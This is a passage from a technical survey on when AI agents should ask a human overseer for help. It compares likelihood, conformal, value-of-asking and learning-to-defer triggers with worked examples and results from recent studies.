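| 10 | 0.45 | 0.061 | Ask | Act | 55% |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.038 | Ask | Act | 72% |

Adding options doesn't change how the top option compares with any rival, but it reverses the decision under both triggers, in opposite directions. Under the likelihood trigger, the agent starts asking at three options, where the top likelihood is 0.79. Under the conformal trigger, the agent stops asking at four, where the runner-up drops to 0.096 and leaves the set. The agent starts asking again only at 68 options, when the top option also falls below 0.10 and the set is empty.

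Which trigger is wrong depends on the extra options. If they are real rivals, the conformal trigger wrongly fails to fire, because with ten options its one-option set misses the right answer 55% of the time. The likelihood trigger correctly fires, since the nine weak rivals are together more likely to include the right answer than the favourite is to be right. If the extra options only copy ones already on the list, the risk of a mistake is still 12%, and the likelihood trigger fires unnecessarily.

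When the added options are real, the decision to ask should change with the number of options. The ratio of the top two likelihoods stays at 7.4 in every row of the table, so a trigger based on it would treat a 12% risk and a 72% risk alike.

### Copies and equally good options

Copies can affect the likelihoods in two ways that need different fixes. When a model writes plans freely, several wordings share the probability of one action, as Holtzman and colleagues described. Suppose the top option on the two-option list appears in nine wordings that split its probability of 0.88 equally. Each wording gets 0.098, so none reaches the conformal threshold of 0.10. The set then contains only the runner-up, at 0.119, and the agent acts on it. Adding up the probabilities of the nine wordings before applying the threshold would prevent this.

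When a model scores each listed option separately, every copy of an option adds to that option's total probability. If the runner-up appears nine times, the top option's probability falls to 0.45, as it would with nine real rivals. Adding up the copies' probabilities makes things worse here, because they total 0.55 and the agent picks the wrong action. The developer has to delete the copies before the model scores the list. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A model that treats buses of two colours as separate options will wrongly predict that repainting some buses makes people switch from driving to taking the bus.

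Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested which of these happens in Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list. The model sorted texts such as bank customers' questions by topic. They started with the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The right label's average probability barely moved, from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have dropped to about 0.49 if the paraphrase had counted as a full extra option. Adding up copies afterwards would therefore work fairly well for Jev. It would not work for a second model they tried, which scores options independently, because the odds of the right label against the two wrong wordings combined typically fell by about 43%.

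Merging also requires someone to decide which actions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical requests to an online service may return different results if something changed in between. For web browsing, equivalence depends on the agent's goal. A wrong merge can hide the choice that matters. If a program describes both of the robot's options as "put the bowl in the microwave", only one option remains and the robot doesn't ask which bowl.

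Without merging, an agent may choose between copies for arbitrary reasons. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave language models several tools that did the same job. Most models favoured either particular tools or particular positions in the list, and rewording the instructions changed which tools they favoured without removing the bias. A high likelihood for one of two interchangeable tools is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a good reason to prefer it. Position affects Jev too. The paraphrase shifted the log-odds between the two original labels by 0.57 when listed first and by 0.36 when listed last. Averaging over several orders reduces this effect, but each order requires another run of the model.

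Extra options can also be distinct and all correct, like the two grasps. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers grew, a language model became more accurate but less confident by most measures. An agent with a likelihood trigger would therefore ask more often as its mistakes became rarer.

### Longer lists also change the comparisons

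The worked example assumes that a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. Choice theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Jev violates it. Rajput and colleagues found that even an unrelated option that got at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds between the right label and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.23. They corrected for random variation between runs, which was 0.15 to 0.17.

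The shift grew steadily as the list got longer. With unrelated options, it was 0.26 at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. With related options, it reached 0.80 at 255. A shift of 1 can move a probability of 0.70 to as low as about 0.46 or as high as about 0.86, which is enough to reverse many decisions about whether to ask. Accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4% with 255 options, most of them unrelated, so the longer list affected the model's choice less than the probabilities that a trigger would use. The shifts come from the quarter or so of cases where both labels were plausible, but these are also the cases where a decision to ask is most likely to be close.

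A general-purpose language model that read the options in its prompt was even less stable. Adding one option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on two versions of an open model and found that neither kept its odds constant. In 22% to 38% of the mistakes on longer lists, the right option had beaten every other option in a two-way comparison.

Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The resulting scores barely depended on the list, shifting by at most 0.02. However, choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list, and with 128 options the gap was nearly 16 points. They recommend using the list to choose an answer and the yes/no questions to get comparable scores. An agent could likewise choose its action from the list and use the "yes"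 probability to decide whether to ask a human, although Rajput and colleagues did not test this as a trigger.

No single correction for the number of options would suit every model. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested language models on facts with up to 60 answer options. Confidence and accuracy both fell as options were added, but at different rates. In the smallest models, confidence fell faster, which reduced their overconfidence. In a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first, so calibration got worse. For the larger models, calibration error levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

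### When conformal coverage survives

The basic conformal proof ranks the scores of the right options and never uses the number of options. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for cases with different numbers of classes. The paper uses it to find the step at which an agent's run went wrong, where the number of steps varies from run to run. The theorem treats the number of classes as a random property of each case, so average coverage holds as long as the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, which requires both to have the same mix of class counts.

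Even when average coverage meets the target, coverage can be far too low for lists of a particular length. Suppose 90% of cases have two options and 10% have ten, with the likelihoods in the table and a coverage target of 85%. Including only the top option would give an average coverage of 84%, just short of the target. Calibration therefore lowers the threshold to 0.119, which includes the second most likely option on two-option lists but not on ten-option lists. Coverage is now 100% with two options and 45% with ten, for an average of 94.5%, well above the target. But the agent asks in every two-option case and acts alone in every ten-option case, where it is wrong 55% of the time.

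Average coverage can also fall short if the mix of cases changes. When half of the cases have ten options, coverage with the same threshold is about 73%. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, saw a similar drop in models that match images to a list of labels. Adding 750 labels without recalibrating reduced coverage from 90% to about 78–80% when they scored options by 1 minus the likelihood, as KnowNo does.

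If the conformal set can contain only options that were right in some calibration case, it cannot include a tool added after calibration. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) shows that coverage then cannot exceed the share of new cases whose right answer appeared in calibration. In its example, with 100 calibration cases and a 50% chance that the next right answer is new, coverage is at most 50%, although the target is 90%.

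### Correcting the score

Some remedies change the score so that one threshold works for lists of any length. The simplest is to divide entropy by its largest possible value, which is log K for K options, to get a number between 0 and 1. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, 2026) use this score as a trigger while training small policies to navigate mazes and solve puzzles. When the normalized entropy is above a fixed threshold, the policy queries a vision-language model for guidance.

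In the worked example, raw entropy rises from 0.53 bits with two options to 3.91 bits with 20, while normalized entropy rises only from 0.53 to 0.91. Some of that rise is appropriate, because the risk of a mistake also increases. But irrelevant options can lower normalized entropy when it should stay the same. Suppose a robot gives two bins a likelihood of 0.5 each, so its normalized entropy is 1. Adding 18 places that the robot gives almost no probability lowers it to about 1 ÷ log₂ 20, or 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot now acts instead of asking, although it still can't tell which bin the person wants.

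*STAPO* instead compares the agent's entropy with what is typical in the same situation. The household agent's raw entropy was high when it took a sensible step towards a countertop with 32 actions available, but low when it made a poor choice with 16. Comparing each value with others from the same situation corrected both misleading scores. This requires several samples from each situation, which are easier to collect in a simulator than in a real home. *STAPO* uses the score to improve training, not to decide when to ask.

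A conformal trigger can use a cumulative score, which adds an option's likelihood to that of every option ranked above it. The set then contains every option whose score is no higher than the calibrated cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9 and ties broken in list order, the worked example gives sets of 1, 3, 8 and 17 options for lists of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The agent therefore sensibly acts when its risk of a mistake is 12% and asks when the risk is 35% or more. When Sharma and Dutta added their 750 labels, coverage with this score fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

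The price is longer lists. Across four harder collections of images, with a coverage target of 90%, Sharma and Dutta found these averages:

| Score | Set coverage | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus likelihood | 69.8% | 1.99 |
| Cumulative likelihood | 84.2% | 9.57 |
| Cumulative likelihood plus a penalty for low rank | 81.8% | 4.32 |

The rank penalty adds 0.01 to an option's score for each place it ranks below the first, which keeps the least likely options out of the set. A score based on rank alone would be useless as a trigger, because every set would be the same size and the agent would either always ask or never ask.

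The cumulative score also fails on short lists. With two options, the running total at the second option is always 1, so any cutoff below 1 excludes that option. The agent then acts without asking, even if its likelihoods are 0.51 and 0.49. Including the option that takes the total past the cutoff, as Simple Set does, avoids this, but the agent then asks whenever its top likelihood is below the cutoff, which is the plain likelihood trigger again.

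### Correcting the threshold

The most direct remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each option count. In the mixed example with an 85% target, the threshold would be 0.88 for two options and 0.061 for ten. The agent would act with two options, where it is right 88% of the time, and ask with ten. A shared threshold gave the opposite decision in both cases. With separate thresholds, overall coverage also stays at or above 85% when the mix of option counts changes, because coverage is at least 85% for each count.

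In *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, Ye (2025) calibrated seven language models separately on four-option exam questions and harder ten-option ones. With a 10% limit on misses, average miss rates were 8.8–9.1% with four options and 9.7–9.9% with ten.

Calibrating separately for each number of options needs a lot of data. At a 95% target, each count requires at least 19 labelled cases before the agent can exclude any option, so covering every count from 2 to 20 takes at least 361. Grouping counts into bands reduces this number but creates jumps between bands. The software for one of the models in *Rigel-Ladon* divides log-odds by a number that depends on the band: 1.91 for two options, 1.76 for three to five, 1.00 for six to ten and 0.5 above that. If the top option has a raw lead of 2 over each of the others, its likelihood is 0.45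 on a list of ten. Adding an eleventh option doubles the lead to 4 and raises the likelihood to 0.85, so an agent with a threshold of 0.8 would ask with ten options but act with eleven.

Results from other kinds of groups suggest that using separate thresholds can make an agent ask a human much more often. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, grouped exam questions by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a threshold for each group with at least 30 cases and used a broader group when a narrow one had fewer. On one benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

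Reweighting is cheaper if the developer knows the new mix of counts. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the share of its count in use divided by its share in calibration. If ten-option cases go from 10% to 50%, each gets a weight of 5, and each two-option case gets 0.56. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, write coverage under such a shift as

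E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − ε))] = 0,

where f(X) is the weight and "covered" is 1 if the set contains the right option and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for ten-option cases and 0 for the rest, the same equation requires the target coverage on ten-option lists.

In the mixed example, reweighting correctly estimates that coverage has fallen to 73%. To bring coverage back above 85%, it lowers the threshold to 0.061, which includes every option on both kinds of list. The agent then asks every time, even in the two-option cases where it could safely act. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights), 400 calibration cases would be equivalent to only 144 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't correct for a number of options that never appeared in calibration.

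When the tools change, the developer can recalibrate on the new list. This restored coverage in Sharma and Dutta's test, but it requires new labelled cases and may change decisions that have nothing to do with the new tool. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) warns that coverage can stay on target while the decisions about old labels change. For example, an assistant that used to book trains without asking might start asking every time because it can now also book ferries. The paper's method compares each label only with the list that existed when the developer added it, so old decisions stay the same, but the method requires labelled examples of every new label. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates a threshold for new classes without labelled examples.

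### Shortening the list

A developer can also remove unlikely options before the agent chooses. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) built a conformal set, deleted the options outside it and asked the language model again. They tested this on lists of 4, 10 and 15 options with a coverage target of 95%, calibrating separately for each length. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

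| Task | Options | Accuracy before pruning | Options in the set | Set coverage | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 4 | 91.5% | 1.17 | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Choosing a tool | 10 | 85.2% | 1.51 | 95.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 15 | 81.4% | 1.97 | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| Exam questions | 4 | 64.0% | 2.56 | 95.8% | 63.8% |
| Exam questions | 10 | 54.8% | 5.53 | 96.1% | 56.3% |
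| Exam questions | 15 | 52.0% | 7.69 | 95.4% | 54.1% |

Coverage stayed on target at every list length, but the sets grew as the list did, so an agent using them as a trigger would probably ask a human more often. For tool choice, pruning recovered 6.4 of the 10 percentage points of accuracy lost with the longer list. Pruning raised accuracy in 19 of the 27 combinations of model, task and length, and 9 of these gains were statistically significant. Accuracy fell in the other 8, but none of those drops was significant. The model's second answer, after pruning, comes from a shorter list, so its likelihoods need their own threshold.

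*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* found a similar benefit from varying the length of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, it chose correctly 76.8% of the time with varying lists and 60.9% with five tools. But a short list can leave out the right tool. With 3,251 tools to search, a fixed list of the five top-ranked tools included the right one for only 64.7% of requests. The agent's likelihoods may not reveal this omission, which is why KnowNo adds an entry for anything not listed.

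None of the studies in this section lengthened an acting agent's list of options and measured whether it then interrupted people too often or too rarely. The experiments with growing lists used text sorting, images, facts, exam questions and single tool choices. Bonetta and colleagues' policies act and ask for help, but they ask another model, and only during training. KnowNo asks a person, but its list always has five options. Vishwakarma and colleagues name thresholds for lists of varying length as an open problem.

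## Asking when the difference in value is large

Correcting for the length of the list doesn't account for how much a mistake would matter, which is the difference between the bin and drink cases. The action values contain this information, but "value gap" can refer to several quantities, and using some of them makes the robot ask at the wrong times.

### Spread, shortfall and the value of asking

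Let Q(a) be the expected value of action a in the current situation, averaged over what the person might want. The **spread** measures how much the K available actions differ. Its two usual forms are

best minus average = max Q − (ΣQ ÷ K)

best minus worst = max Q − min Q.

The **shortfall** measures how much worse the intended action is than the best one:

shortfall = max Q − Q(intended action).

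If w is what the person wants and the overseer always picks the best option, the **value of asking** is

value of asking = E[max Q(a, w)] − E[Q(intended action, w)],

where E averages over the possible wishes. The agent can choose a different action for each wish only if it asks. The table gives all these quantities for the four cases, using the true values for the bowls.

| Case | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Shortfall | Value of asking | Right decision |
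|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two good grasps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act |
| B: metal or plastic bowl | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Ask |
| C: two bins | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.14 | Ask |
| D: two drinks | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.012 | Act |

The expected values of the two bins are 0.81 and 0.74, so best minus average is 0.035. That is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking, although asking is worth 0.14. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would give the right decision in all four cases, as would using best minus worst with a threshold of 0.05. But if the person were equally likely to want either bin, both bins would have an expected value of 0.775. The value of asking would rise to 0.175, but the spread would fall to 0, the same as for the mug, so no threshold on the spread could separate the bins from the mug.

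This happens whenever the uncertainty is about what the person wants. If the likelier of two options is right with probability p, and choosing the wrong one loses g, then

best minus worst = (2p − 1) × g

value of asking = (1 − p) × g.

As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the spread grows from 0 to g and the value of asking falls from g/2 to 0. For the bins, g is 0.35, so at p = 0.99 the spread is 0.343 but asking is worth only 0.0035. A robot that asks when the spread is large will therefore ask when it is almost sure, and will act without asking when p is near 0.5, where asking is most valuable.

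Bad options also increase the spread between the best value and the average. Suppose the robot could do eight useless things with the mug, each worth 0, besides the two good grasps. The average drops to 0.19 and the spread rises to 0.76, but the robot would never choose the useless actions and still has no reason to ask.

The shortfall avoids this problem, but it is zero whenever the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It can be positive only if the choice and the values come from different sources, such as a policy that imitates people and a separately trained network that rates its actions. Even then, an agent that relies on the ratings can switch to the higher-rated action without asking a human.

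### Advice budgets and critical states

Researchers first used the spread between the best and worst action values to decide when a teacher should give advice, rather than when a learner should ask for it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and advice from a trained teacher can speed this up. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a teacher that can give advice only a fixed number of times. It can give all its advice at the start or save it for situations whose importance, usually measured by the spread, passes a threshold. The original paper on this method appeared in 2013.

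A budget doesn't show whether a particular piece of advice is worth giving. *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020) suggested penalizing the teacher during training for each piece of feedback, which is closer to how the value of asking works. The teacher's choice of advice is also a problem because, according to *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), teachers usually recommend the action with the highest value under their own action values, although the student may not be able to follow it up as well.

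Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used the spread to help people judge a robot. They call a state critical if it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. On an empty motorway, a self-driving car can speed up or slow down a little without consequences, but if the car in front brakes hard, it must brake too. They tried two definitions:

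- the entropy of the policy is below a threshold;
- best minus average is above a threshold.

The entropy definition selects states where the policy's entropy is low, whereas a likelihood trigger makes the agent ask when entropy is high. Huang and colleagues trained their policies to act as randomly as possible wherever this did not reduce the reward, so low entropy was a sign that the choice of action mattered.

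The paper found the value-based definition more reliable than the entropy-based one, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as 1, a policy can choose randomly between 2 and 10 and always steer the same way. Its entropy is high even if steering that way is essential.

But a robot doesn't necessarily need help in a critical state. Huang and colleagues asked 72 people when they would take over from a program playing Pong, a table-tennis video game. Almost half of those who had seen it handle critical states correctly still chose to take over in a similar state. A trigger based on the spread would also interrupt people when the robot doesn't need help. It can also miss a critical state, because it relies on the robot's own values. A car that has never learned that a red light matters gives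 similar values to stopping and driving on.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, describe both kinds of error in driving. A car following another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has one good action and several that cause a crash. The spread is large, but the car is in no danger as long as it keeps its speed. Just before an unavoidable collision, every action is equally bad, so the spread is close to zero. Using the spread to search for failures in a simulated driving policy uncovered only slightly more unsafe behaviour than using a simple rule based on the distance to the car in front. A classifier trained on people's judgements of danger did better, raising the median share of unsafe moments in one scenario from 21% to 32%.

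Just before a collision, the car's options may differ little in value, so a rule that asks only when the difference is large would not ask. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the overseer can do. If all the options are worth 0.10 and the overseer can only choose among them, asking gains nothing. If the overseer can take the wheel and achieve 0.95, asking gains 0.85.

### Values that depend on who continues

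In a 2026 chess study, the machine advises the human, so the roles are the reverse of an agent asking an overseer. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, wanted to know when a program should replace a player's move and with what. They calculate the benefit of replacing it with move a as

benefit = Q(a) − V,

where V is the average value of the player's possible moves, weighted by how likely the player is to make each one. The weights solve the problem of the eight useless actions, because moves that nobody would make hardly affect the average. In the bowls case, V is (0.97 × 0.10) + (0.03 × 0.95) = 0.1255, so switching to the plastic bowl has a benefit of about 0.82.

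Q and V both assume that the person plays the rest of the game. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, recommends the move that is best if perfect play follows. That move may lead to a position that an ordinary player can't handle. Narayanan and colleagues instead trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. They recommended the move with the highest predicted result for a player of that strength.

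In simulations from 500,000 positions, this method beat both Stockfish's move and the player's own move at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points for weak players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points for strong players rated 2400. When the program intervened several times per game, the advantage lasted until it was replacing about half of the moves at the lowest rating, or about 5% at the highest. Beyond that, the program plays so much of the game that predictions about the human player no longer apply.

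The researchers also recruited 20 players for 600 games. Each game started from a position just after the human's usual move, Stockfish's move or the new method's move, and the player finished it against a program. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with the new method than with either alternative. Higher-rated players did no better with it than with Stockfish. These games don't show how much the method would help in normal play, because the researchers chose positions where they expected an advantage of at least 20 points. The actual advantage was more than 35 points for the weakest players and absent for the strongest, so the estimates of these gaps were inaccurate even though they came from a model trained on millions of games.

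An agent that must carry on alone after asking for help has the same problem. If the overseer picks a grasp that is worth 0.95 if the overseer finishes the task but only 0.60 if the robot does, the robot should use 0.60 to estimate the value of asking.

### Equal risk, different need for help

Lin and colleagues define a more general quantity called the intervention advantage:

intervention advantage = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h],

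where h is the history so far and U is how well the task turns out. If the intervention is a question, this is the value of asking. The agent can also calculate it for undoing the last step or handing over the whole task, and then choose the best intervention.

In the earlier examples of opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person, suppose the chance of error is 20% in both cases, but opening the wrong file reduces value by 0.01 and emailing the wrong person reduces it by 0.80. With a perfect overseer, asking is worth 0.002 for the file and 0.16 for the recipient. If asking itself reduces value by 0.05, the agent should ask only about the recipient, although the risk of error is the same.

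Acting first is more attractive if the person can correct the agent afterwards. Let D be the damage done before the correction, k the effort of correcting and c the cost of asking. If one correction is enough, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × (D + k) > c.

If a mistake does no damage and correcting it takes no more effort than answering a question, asking first is never better, because the person has to correct only the mistakes but would have to answer every question.

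*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested this with REVOIR, a method that compares the estimated value of asking with that of acting and perhaps being corrected. An agent using REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions. The total number of clarifying questions and corrections also fell, whereas it rose with every other method.

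Real people may give less useful corrections than simulated users. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with a planning agent that lacked some of the facts it needed. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that relies on corrections may therefore need several attempts, and someone has to notice the mistake first.

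Accurate predictions of failure don't guarantee that intervening will help. The machine critic in the experiments described earlier, from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), had an AUROC of 0.94, so it nearly always rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one. Yet when the critic intervened, one agent's success rate on a question-answering test fell by about 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed.

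They recommend testing a critic on 50 tasks, with and without intervention, before using it. In a simulated household where the agent failed 89% of the time, the trial showed that the critic's intervention fixed about 12% of the failing runs but caused about 56% of the successful ones to fail. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, and in the full test it raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The same kind of trial would work for a trigger that asks a human for help.

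### Where the values come from

Some reinforcement learning methods produce action values as a by-product. Huang and colleagues' policies each had a **critic**, a network that learns to predict the total reward after each action. Policies that imitate people have no critic, because demonstrations show what to do but don't score the alternatives.

Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, added a **success predictor** to an imitation policy for robots that open doors. They trained it on about 2,900 demonstrations and most of about 9,000 robot runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Each moment's target was

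value = γ^Δ × result,

where the result is 1 for success and −1 for failure, γ is below 1 and Δ is the distance to the end of the run. The value is near 0 at the start and approaches −1 just before a failure, so the robot doesn't learn to treat the harmless early part of a failed run as dangerous. They got the best results by measuring distance as the change in the camera image, not as time, which keeps passing when a robot is stuck.

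The robot asked for help when the value stayed at or below −0.15 for two seconds. On more than 2,000 real runs, 86% of the alarms were correct, and they caught 81% of the failures. With a plain classifier that gave every moment in a failed run the same label, 73% of the alarms were correct and 74% of the failures were caught. Catching 97% of failures would have meant a false-positive rate of 57%. The predictor learned from runs of older policies, so its values may be too low for a better new policy, which would then ask too often. A more basic limitation is that it estimates how likely the robot is to fail without estimating how much a person could help.

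Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used the **variance of the return**, where the return R is the total reward from now on. Their method, HULA, makes the agent ask when

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

is above a threshold. The agent can learn both averages step by step during ordinary training. If r is the next reward, R′ is the return after it and γ discounts later rewards, then R = r + γR′, and squaring gives

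E[R²] = r² + 2γr × E[R′] + γ² × E[R′²]

for a fixed r. HULA therefore needs no expert during training. In small grid worlds, it used its calls to an expert as well as or better than an agent that had practised with thousands of such calls. On a slippery grid with traps, it asked near the traps, where a slip would end the run.

Variance has a serious weakness as a trigger, because it can be as low when the agent usually fails as when it usually succeeds. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is now the chance of success. It is 0.0475 whether the agent succeeds 5% or 95% of the time, and 0 if the agent always fails. This may be one reason HULA needed so much human control in the cup-stacking test described earlier, where the robot never succeeded alone.

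Another approach is to simulate what would happen. Narayanan and colleagues played 64 simulated games from each position to compare moves. Robots can use a world model in the same way, but a model trained mostly on successes may predict success for everything. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls a model "failure-insensitive" if its predictions don't distinguish between actions that succeed and those that fail. It also measures optimism, the share of failing action sequences that the model values above 0.5. The robot would have no reason to ask if its model gave both bowls the same value, whether that was 0.9, which is too optimistic, or 0.2, which is not.

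Many tasks have no score to learn from. For example, nobody records how satisfied a person was with a tidied kitchen. REVOIR instead has a language model list what the user might want and rate each possible action against each wish. This requires no training, but if the same model also chooses the action, its rating may repeat the error that led to the choice.

### When the values are wrong

Suppose the robot has the two values swapped, with the metal bowl at 0.95 and the plastic one at 0.10. It intends to take the metal bowl, so the shortfall is 0 and a robot using the shortfall acts. The spread, best minus average, is still 0.425, so a robot using the spread asks and avoids the accident. But the spread would be the same if the values were right, so this robot would ask every time it had to choose between a metal and a plastic bowl, whether or not it knew which to use.

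If the robot treats its value estimates as certain, it also estimates the value of asking as 0, so it needs to allow for the possibility that they are wrong. If u is the chance that it has swapped the two bowls' values, asking is worth u × 0.85, which exceeds the 0.05 penalty for asking when u is above about 6%. One way to estimate u is to train ten critics and see how often they disagree. If nine rate the metal bowl higher and one rates the plastic bowl higher, the estimate of u is 0.1, asking is worth 0.085 and the robot asks. This doesn't help if all ten learned from the same data and make the same mistake.

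Singi and colleagues describe an earlier method, RCMP, in which the agent asks when the estimates of several value functions vary widely. This variation is a reason to ask only if the value functions differ on which action is best. Ten value functions might give the mug task values anywhere from 0.7 to 1, but if each gives both grasps the same value, the agent has no reason to ask which grasp to use.

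Random errors also make gaps look larger than they are. Suppose the robot estimates the value of each grasp with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true gap between the two grasps is 0, but the estimated gap averages 0.11, more than twice the cost of asking. The higher of the two estimates is too high by 0.056 on average, and with ten equally good grasps the highest would be too high by 0.154. Picking the best of several questions leads to the same kind of overestimate. If five useless questions have estimated values with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them appears to be worth about 0.058 on average, just enough for the agent to ask it.

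A developer who rescales the values must also rescale the penalty for asking. Discounting can also hide the later effects of early mistakes. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a loss of 0.85 that occurs 300 steps later counts as only 0.04 now, too little for the agent to ask.

### Estimating the worth of a question

Language-model agents can directly estimate the value of asking a question by imagining the possible answers. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with asking a fixed number of questions and with using a confidence threshold, and chose the best settings for both alternatives afterwards. Estimating the value of asking needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives the average reward, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in their guessing game about animals and medical conditions.

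| Cost per question | Value of asking | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

In the last row, the agent could have scored 0 by asking nothing, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. Its beliefs were less well calibrated for medical conditions than for animals, and errors in them had a large effect because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. Still, its results were best at low and moderate costs, where most of the useful questions are.

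REVOIR provides a cleaner test of whether value is a better basis for asking than uncertainty, because it was compared with a version of itself that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4 mini, that version and an entropy threshold gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. It asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. It also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 percentage points. Extra answers shouldn't make an agent worse, so part of this advantage probably comes from how REVOIR uses answers, not from when it asks.

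Without reliable probabilities, an agent could consider the worst case instead. Tang and colleagues define the value of a missing fact as the loss that the safest plan can still suffer if the agent doesn't learn it:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true).

Measured as a plain difference in value, the regret is 0 for the mug, 0.85 for the bowls, 0.35 for the bins and 0.03 for the drinks. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot makes the right decision in all four cases, even though the policy is 97% confident about the metal bowl. The drawback is that the robot would still ask about the bins even if it were 99.9% sure which one the person wanted.

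A fact can greatly affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a sweet factory has out-of-date prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the factory should ask about that price.

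Current models are poor at telling such facts apart. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, in which many of the facts that mattered had a similar-sounding twin that didn't matter. One model hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins before submitting their first plans. On the larger tasks, they learned the twins at least as often as the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked about 11 questions per task on these larger tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans couldn't be carried out, although it planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts from the start.

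## Learning from data when to defer

Estimating how much a question would help requires action values, which are often missing or wrong. A developer can instead record how the agent and the overseer each perform in the same situations, then train a rule that predicts which of them should decide. Researchers call this learning to defer. Deferring means handing over the decision completely, so the overseer's answer stands even if it is wrong.

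*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for skin cancer and can pass a case to a doctor. The program is bad at spotting melanomas that have no pigment, so a rule based on its own uncertainty would pass all of these to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should decide these cases itself.

### The loss and the optimal rule

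The training loss charges for the agent's errors when it acts, and for the overseer's errors plus a cost c when it defers:

loss = (1 − d) × [agent wrong] + d × ([overseer wrong] + c).

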